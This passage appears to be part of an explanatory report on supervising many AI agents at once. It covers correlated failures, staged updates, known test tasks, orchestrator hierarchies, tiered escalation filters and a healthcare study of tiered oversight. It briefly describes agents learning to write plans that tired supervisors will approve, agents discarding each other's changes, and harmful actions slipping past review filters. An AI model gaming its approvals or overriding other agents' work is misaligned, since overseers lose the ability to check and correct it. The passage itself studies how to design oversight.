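Combining copies of one model can still help if they work from different evidence. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to identify members of the public from recordings of council meetings. Three versions received different examples or context, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any version alone. A supervisor could have one agent check a backup by restoring it and another by comparing its contents with the live data, instead of having both read the same log.

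### When most of the agents are faulty

Suppose the faulty price tool has reached 600 of 1,000 agents, and the other 400 still use the old version. Outlier detection will then flag the 400 sound agents, because the 600 wrong prices define what is normal. If the supervisor stops the flagged agents, only faulty agents will be left running.

Voting fails in the same way, and adding voters makes a wrong result more likely. If the supervisor asks three randomly chosen agents for the price of an item, a majority will give the wrong price about 65% of the time. With nine agents, the figure is 73%, and a vote of all 1,000 is certain to be wrong. Once the tool has reached every agent, there are no outliers to find, so the population looks healthy.

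An aggregate display may be more useful here than a comparison between agents. If the average recorded price jumps from $40 to about $2,400 in an hour, a chart of that average will show it, and the supervisor doesn't need to know which agents are typical. This is close to the situation in which aggregate displays worked well for robots, because a fault that affects most members in the same way is a property of the group. But the display has to include a number that the fault affects, and the count of finished tasks would not change.

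### Reducing the number that fail together

Mixing models makes agents less likely to fail together and can limit how many do. Suppose an organisation divides 1,000 agents equally among four models, each with a 1% chance of failing completely on a given day. If the models fail independently, splitting the agents this way raises the chance of losing at least 250 that day from 1% to 3.9%, but lowers the chance of losing all 1,000 from 1% to one in 100 million. The average loss is still ten agents a day. A fault in one model can affect at most a quarter of the agents, so the sound ones remain the majority and outlier detection can still work.

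Real models don't fail independently, so the benefit is smaller than this. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had agents write 48 versions of the same program, using various models and programming languages, and ran each on a million random inputs. Many versions failed on the same inputs, but taking the majority result from groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of them without changing the model.

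Using models from different companies does not reliably make their failures different. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of simulated financial markets, found that two capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes choosing models by comparing their writing. If compressing two models' answers together saves little space compared with compressing them separately, the answers share few patterns. Among 38 models, the pairs whose writing differed most on a refined version of this measure had about half as much correlated failure, beyond what chance would produce, as the most similar pairs. The measure is a promising way to shortlist models, but the relationship was modest, and an organisation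 would still need to test a shortlisted pair on its own tasks.

A mixed population also takes more work to run. Someone has to maintain instructions and tools for each model and test every change several times, and some of the models may be weaker. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, takes less work. In Begin and colleagues' markets, this reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear loss of accuracy. Neither approach protects against a faulty tool that every agent uses.

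**Staged updates** address that problem. An organisation can give a new tool, instruction or model to ten agents, then 100, then all of them. The first stage would probably have exposed the price tool, because it was wrong every time. Subtler faults need larger trials. If an update spoils 5% of tasks, a trial of ten tasks has about a 40% chance of including a spoiled one, and a trial of 100 has a chance of over 99%. The trial reveals the fault only if someone checks the results properly. Staging also delays updates, and running two versions at once causes confusion. It can't reveal a fault that appears only on a certain date, or one that was already in the old version.

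**Known test tasks** work particularly well when a fault is widespread. The supervisor gives agents some tasks with answers that people have already verified, and compares the results with those answers rather than with other agents' results. If 600 of 1,000 agents have the price fault, checking ten at random will miss it only about once in 10,000 times, but if only ten agents have a fault, the same check will miss it 90% of the time. Outlier detection works better on rare faults, so the two methods complement each other. Test tasks take up the agents' time and reveal only the faults they trigger, and people have to keep them similar to the real work.

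**Outside standards of correctness** apply the same idea to real work. An ordinary program can compare the recorded prices with the supplier's invoices, or a person can check a sample. Neither result depends on how many agents agree. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) makes a related recommendation for an investment system in which 21 agents build portfolios by different methods. If they all run on one model, their apparent diversity could amount to "a single hidden bet", so the paper suggests adding conventional software that does not depend on a language model. Such checks often take little effort to run once they exist, but many tasks, such as writing a market analysis, have no reference record to check against. For those tasks, the supervisor has to rely on human judgement for at least some of the work.

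### One repair for every agent

The same sharing that spreads a fault also makes it easier to fix. Someone has to repair worn motors in 600 robots one at a time, but a single correction can reach 600 agents that have the same faulty tool. Fixing the agents separately, at five minutes each, would take 50 hours. In the Bun port, forbidding a few commands stopped all the agents from discarding each other's changes. Reid and colleagues also list easier maintenance and more predictable behaviour among the possible benefits of standardising on one model. Predictability helps with testing because a weakness found in one agent is probably present in the others.

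The correction stops new errors, but somebody still has to find every price that the 600 agents recorded and work out which orders and invoices used it. That is much easier if the organisation has logged which version of the tool each agent was using and when.

A repair is also an update, so a hurried one can introduce a new fault in every agent at once. If the old fault is still causing damage, the supervisor can pause the affected agents and then test the repair on a few of them. Returning all the agents to the previous version is often quicker, but that works only if the organisation has kept that version and the provider still offers the model it ran on.

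## Can automated supervisors extend one person's reach?

Automated supervisors can let one person oversee far more agents by settling most decisions themselves and passing on the few that need human judgement. The person then depends on the supervisors for every decision they don't pass on. Robotics researchers extended an operator's reach by making each command affect many robots, but this does little to reduce the work of checking the results.

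### One command for many robots

An operator can steer a flock of any size through one leader, but a larger flock responds more slowly. Suppose the leader is at the end of a row and the other robots follow the averaging rule. In a row of four, the gap between the leader's heading and theirs eventually halves about every eight rounds. In a row of 20, halving it takes about 310 rounds. Choosing a leader in the middle of that row cuts this to about 87 rounds.

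Smaller subgroups respond faster but give the operator more to manage. An operator with a fan-out of five could direct five groups of 40 robots instead of five single robots, as long as every robot in a group can follow the same order and a group needs no more attention than one robot.

Some systems divide the work among the robots for the operator. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), the operator marks regions of interest on a tablet, which sets how much of its time the swarm should spend in each place. The robots keep moving to reduce the difference between that target and where the swarm has actually been. If the target is 60% in the north and 40% in the south, and the swarm has so far split its time evenly, robots move north. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a similar system in which one touchscreen gesture becomes a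 target for every rover. The operator watches the rovers' progress and then draws the next target. The 2020 paper argues that this approach frees the operator from managing individual robots, but it left the effect on mental workload for a later experiment.

As in sport, a team can prepare a play that gives different robots different jobs, and the supervisor then only has to call it. The order "search this building" might send two robots to watch the exits, four to search the rooms and one to relay messages. Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argue that the supervisor and the subordinates need a shared model of how each task divides into smaller ones. The supervisor can then hand over a whole job or specify just one part of it.

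Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested plays in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision*. In three experiments, people directed up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They called plays, steered the robots point by point, or had both options. The researchers concluded that the flexible interface improved performance, but the teams were small. Perceptronics Solutions (2007) still found little research on how people supervise uncrewed vehicles, particularly with help from automation.

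Large swarms have also relied on several people. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes a team with five human roles in DARPA's field exercises. The commander set objectives and changed the plan but did not directly command the swarm. An operator tracked the situation, reported to the commander and recommended tactics. The other roles were health engineer, field operations officer and support staff. The commander could oversee the swarm partly because colleagues decided what was worth reporting.

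### Orchestrators as middle managers

Software agents can take over some of those intermediate jobs. An orchestrator does roughly what a play does, except that it decides who should do what after it receives the goal. It too has a limited span of control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, points out that a central orchestrator can become a bottleneck and a single point of failure. If each orchestrator can handle 20 agents, a population of 1,000 needs 50 orchestrators. That is still too many for one person to follow closely, so the organisation needs three more above them.

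Each layer puts more distance between the person and the work. Suppose agent A gives a task to agent B, which gives part of it to agent C. A may have no direct view of C, so Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report, for example with a quality score of 0.87. A then has to judge how well B monitors, because the signature proves who wrote the report but the score could still be wrong.

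Instructions can also go wrong as they pass down a chain of agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may carry out any request that breaks no explicit rule. A slight misunderstanding at the top can then pass through several agents unquestioned. They want agents to stop and ask when a permitted request is ambiguous in context, so somebody must be available to answer.

### What reaches the person

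Suppose 1,000 agents each take 20 consequential actions an hour, such as sending an email, spending money or changing live data. That makes 20,000 actions an hour, and the organisation wants a person to decide 0.1% of them. One way to arrange this is as follows:

1. An agent proposes an action, and the system holds it.
2. Ordinary software applies fixed rules. It allows actions on an approved list, blocks forbidden ones and sends the rest to a first tier of reviewing agents.
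3. A first-tier reviewer reads the action and its context. It approves the action, returns it with an objection or passes it up.
4. A more specialised second tier does the same.
5. The person receives what is left, with the reviewers' reasons and the evidence.

The numbers might look like this, though the split between the stages is invented:

| Stage | Actions received per hour | Decided here | Passed up |
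|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 20,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| First-tier reviewers | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Second-tier reviewers | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Person | 20 | 20 | – |

The person gets 20 escalated cases an hour and has three minutes for each. The filter allows or blocks the other 19,980 actions without the person ever seeing them. Even in the 20 escalated cases, the person mostly knows only what the reviewers included.

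Suppose ten of the 20,000 actions are harmful, and the filter escalates nine of them but allows the tenth. Even if the person judges every escalated case correctly, one harmful action goes through each hour. If the person misses a third of the harmful cases they review, four go through. If the filter escalated all ten, the same person would still miss about three.

Random checks are unlikely to find the action that the filter missed. Someone who checked 20 of the 19,980 actions each hour would have about a one-in-1,000 chance of finding it. Testing the filter on known bad actions in a test environment is more informative. If the filter misses a tenth of such actions, a test with 100 will reveal about ten misses. These tests matter most when the reviewers run on the same model as the agents and may share their blind spots.

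The person also has to average less than three minutes per case, because cases arrive unevenly. In the standard queueing model, if each case takes two minutes on average, cases wait about four minutes. At two and a half minutes per case, the wait is more than 12 minutes, and at three, the queue keeps growing. A faulty tool that all the agents use could also produce hundreds of cases at once.

### Choosing the 20 cases

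Tomašev and colleagues would base the choice mainly on whether someone can undo the damage. If a reversible task fails, the system can automatically give it to another agent. If an important and irreversible task fails, the system should stop it immediately or refer it to a person. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) similarly describes escalation as weighing the burden of interrupting someone against the risk of letting the agent continue.

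As with alerts, whether a review is worthwhile depends on how much time it could save. If a wrong action would take ten hours to repair, a three-minute review is worthwhile when it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing that action. For a five-minute repair, the chance would have to be above 60%. Errors in a draft are therefore usually not worth escalating, but a deletion of live data may be, even if the agent is probably right.

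More actions may pass this test than one person can review. If 100 do so each hour, the person has 36 seconds for each. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests may start approving them by habit. They recommend letting routine work through smoothly and demanding more thought, for example by requiring a written justification, only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. An organisation can also assign more reviewers, slow the agents down or give them fewer powers. The easiest solution is to raise the threshold until only 20 cases remain, but then the reviewer's available time determines what gets reviewed, rather than the level of risk.

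Foster would enforce the most important limits in a small, trusted program outside the agent, so the agent can't skip them however it plans its work. Such a program can reliably hold every payment above $10,000 for approval. It is less useful when the danger depends on what a text means, as with an email that makes a promise the company can't keep.

Foster, like Tomašev and colleagues, treats human attention as a scarce resource and makes escalation part of the system's design. Both arguments are conceptual, and neither paper measures how many mistakes a supervisor catches under the rules it proposes.

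### A test of tiered review in healthcare

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, tested a system of this kind on medical questions. Software first chooses the expert roles a case needs, such as nurse, pharmacist or cardiologist, then places up to three agents in the first tier, two in the second and one in the third. Each agent gives a risk level, a confidence score, its reasons and a recommendation on whether to escalate. If any agent or the tier as a whole recommends escalation, the next tier can accept the case or return it with feedback. A final agent reads all the opinions and decides.

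The table shows results with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The alternatives included voting, debate between models and extra safety instructions.

| Test | One model asked directly | Best alternative | Tiered system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate answers to risky medical prompts | 48.5% | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| Triage choices that match a specified ethical attribute | 53.2% | 57.1% | 62.0% |
| Multiple-choice questions on health | 90.8% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
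| Safe answers despite manipulated images | 84.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% |

The tiered system came first on all four, but some of its leads were small. On the risky prompts, it led the best alternative by 4.0 points, and its own score had a margin of error of 3.8. The triage result is clearer, with a lead of 4.9 points and a margin of error of 2.2.

Putting the strongest models in the first tier was nearly as safe as using them in every tier, while starting with weaker models was less safe. Removing the first tier also did the most harm, but this result is hard to interpret because the test used a fifth benchmark, on which the paper describes lower scores as safer but treats higher ones as better. Still, both results make sense, since later tiers can't review a case that the first tier never escalates. An organisation that wants to save money may therefore do better to use weaker models in the later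 tiers than in the first.

The second tier accepted 85.0% of the cases that the first tier sent up, and the third accepted 70.1% of those sent up by the second. The upper tiers therefore did some filtering too, but these rates don't show whether they were right to return the rest.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues also found that the system's final agent was usually more confident when the system escalated a case to a human. Many of these cases had confidence above 0.90 and a risk rating of high or critical, so a rule that escalated only when confidence was low would have missed them.

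Six doctors took part in a user study of 20 triage cases. For each case, a doctor first chose a treatment, then saw a flowchart of the agents' assessments and the system's recommendation, and rated both. The system got 8 of the 20 cases right without the doctors' feedback and 12 with it. The doctors themselves averaged 51.8%. Feedback corrected four answers and spoiled none, which is encouraging but weak evidence. If feedback were equally likely to help or to harm, four changes would all be improvements one time in 16.

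The doctors broadly agreed about when a person should look at a case, but not about how far to trust the system's answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean none, their agreement was 0.61 on whether the case needed human oversight, 0.26 on whether the system's recommendation was appropriate, and −0.10 on how confident they were that it had dealt with the main safety risks. The decision to rely on the filter could therefore depend heavily on who the supervisor is.

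All of this evidence comes from healthcare, and the agents answered set questions instead of working for hours with access to live systems. The doctors also had a short list of cases to consider, not a new case every three minutes.

### Organising the work and judging it

Ethan Mollick, who teaches and researches management, argues that agents now need much less human organisation than he had expected. In an October 2026 essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he describes asking OpenAI's Codex to brainstorm ideas for an article and choose one. Codex started three agents. When he described three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen agents and worked out the remaining details.

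His main example is the proof that OpenAI announced in September for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Thousands of agents worked on it for 88 hours and exchanged about 2.7 million messages, more than eight a second. OpenAI set the goals, divided the agents into groups and moved the effort to Navier–Stokes as they made progress. Codex passed the best ideas between the groups, and the agents otherwise organised themselves.

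This case is impressive, but it relies on OpenAI's account, and Mollick bases the rest of his argument mostly on his own use of the tools. A proof also suits light supervision unusually well, because mathematicians can check it at the end and a wrong step along the way harms nobody, whereas an agent can't take back a wrong email sent to 10,000 customers.

Mollick adds that he doesn't know how well self-organising agents handle the long, routine work that fills most of an organisation's time. He also treats the Hugging Face attack as a warning that these agents can take an unexpected direction. They may need less help organising their work, but somebody still has to judge whether they are doing the right thing.

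Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that people gradually lose the ability to make that judgement. They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over routine work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, yet still has to step in when something unusual happens. The supervisor in the example above has this problem because the filter handles the ordinary cases from which people learn what normal looks like.

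They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. A tired supervisor approves plans that are fluent and easy to skim. If developers then use those approvals to train the agents, the agents learn to produce plans that are easy to approve, which gives the next supervisor even less reason to look closely.

The paper reviews existing research and reports no experiment of its own. Some of that research is only indirectly relevant, such as early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show weaker brain connectivity. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did take shortcuts when reviewing agents' work, but a single round of interviews can't show whether their skills had declined. Mitchell and colleagues base their warning about the feedback loop on reasoning and did not measure the loop itself. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as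 they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent needs them to authorise actions while a long plan is under way.

Several of their remedies would fit the 20-case example. The supervisor could record a decision before seeing the reviewers' recommendation, as the doctors did. The organisation could plant known errors among the cases and arrange a break, a change of task or more training when the supervisor misses them. It could also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may adjust their behaviour to score well on it.

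To preserve skill, they recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest giving people some tasks that an agent could do more efficiently. Such practice takes time away from reviewing. At three minutes per case, a supervisor can decide at most 160 cases in an eight-hour day, or 140 if they spend an hour practicing. A second person or the filter would have to decide the other 20.
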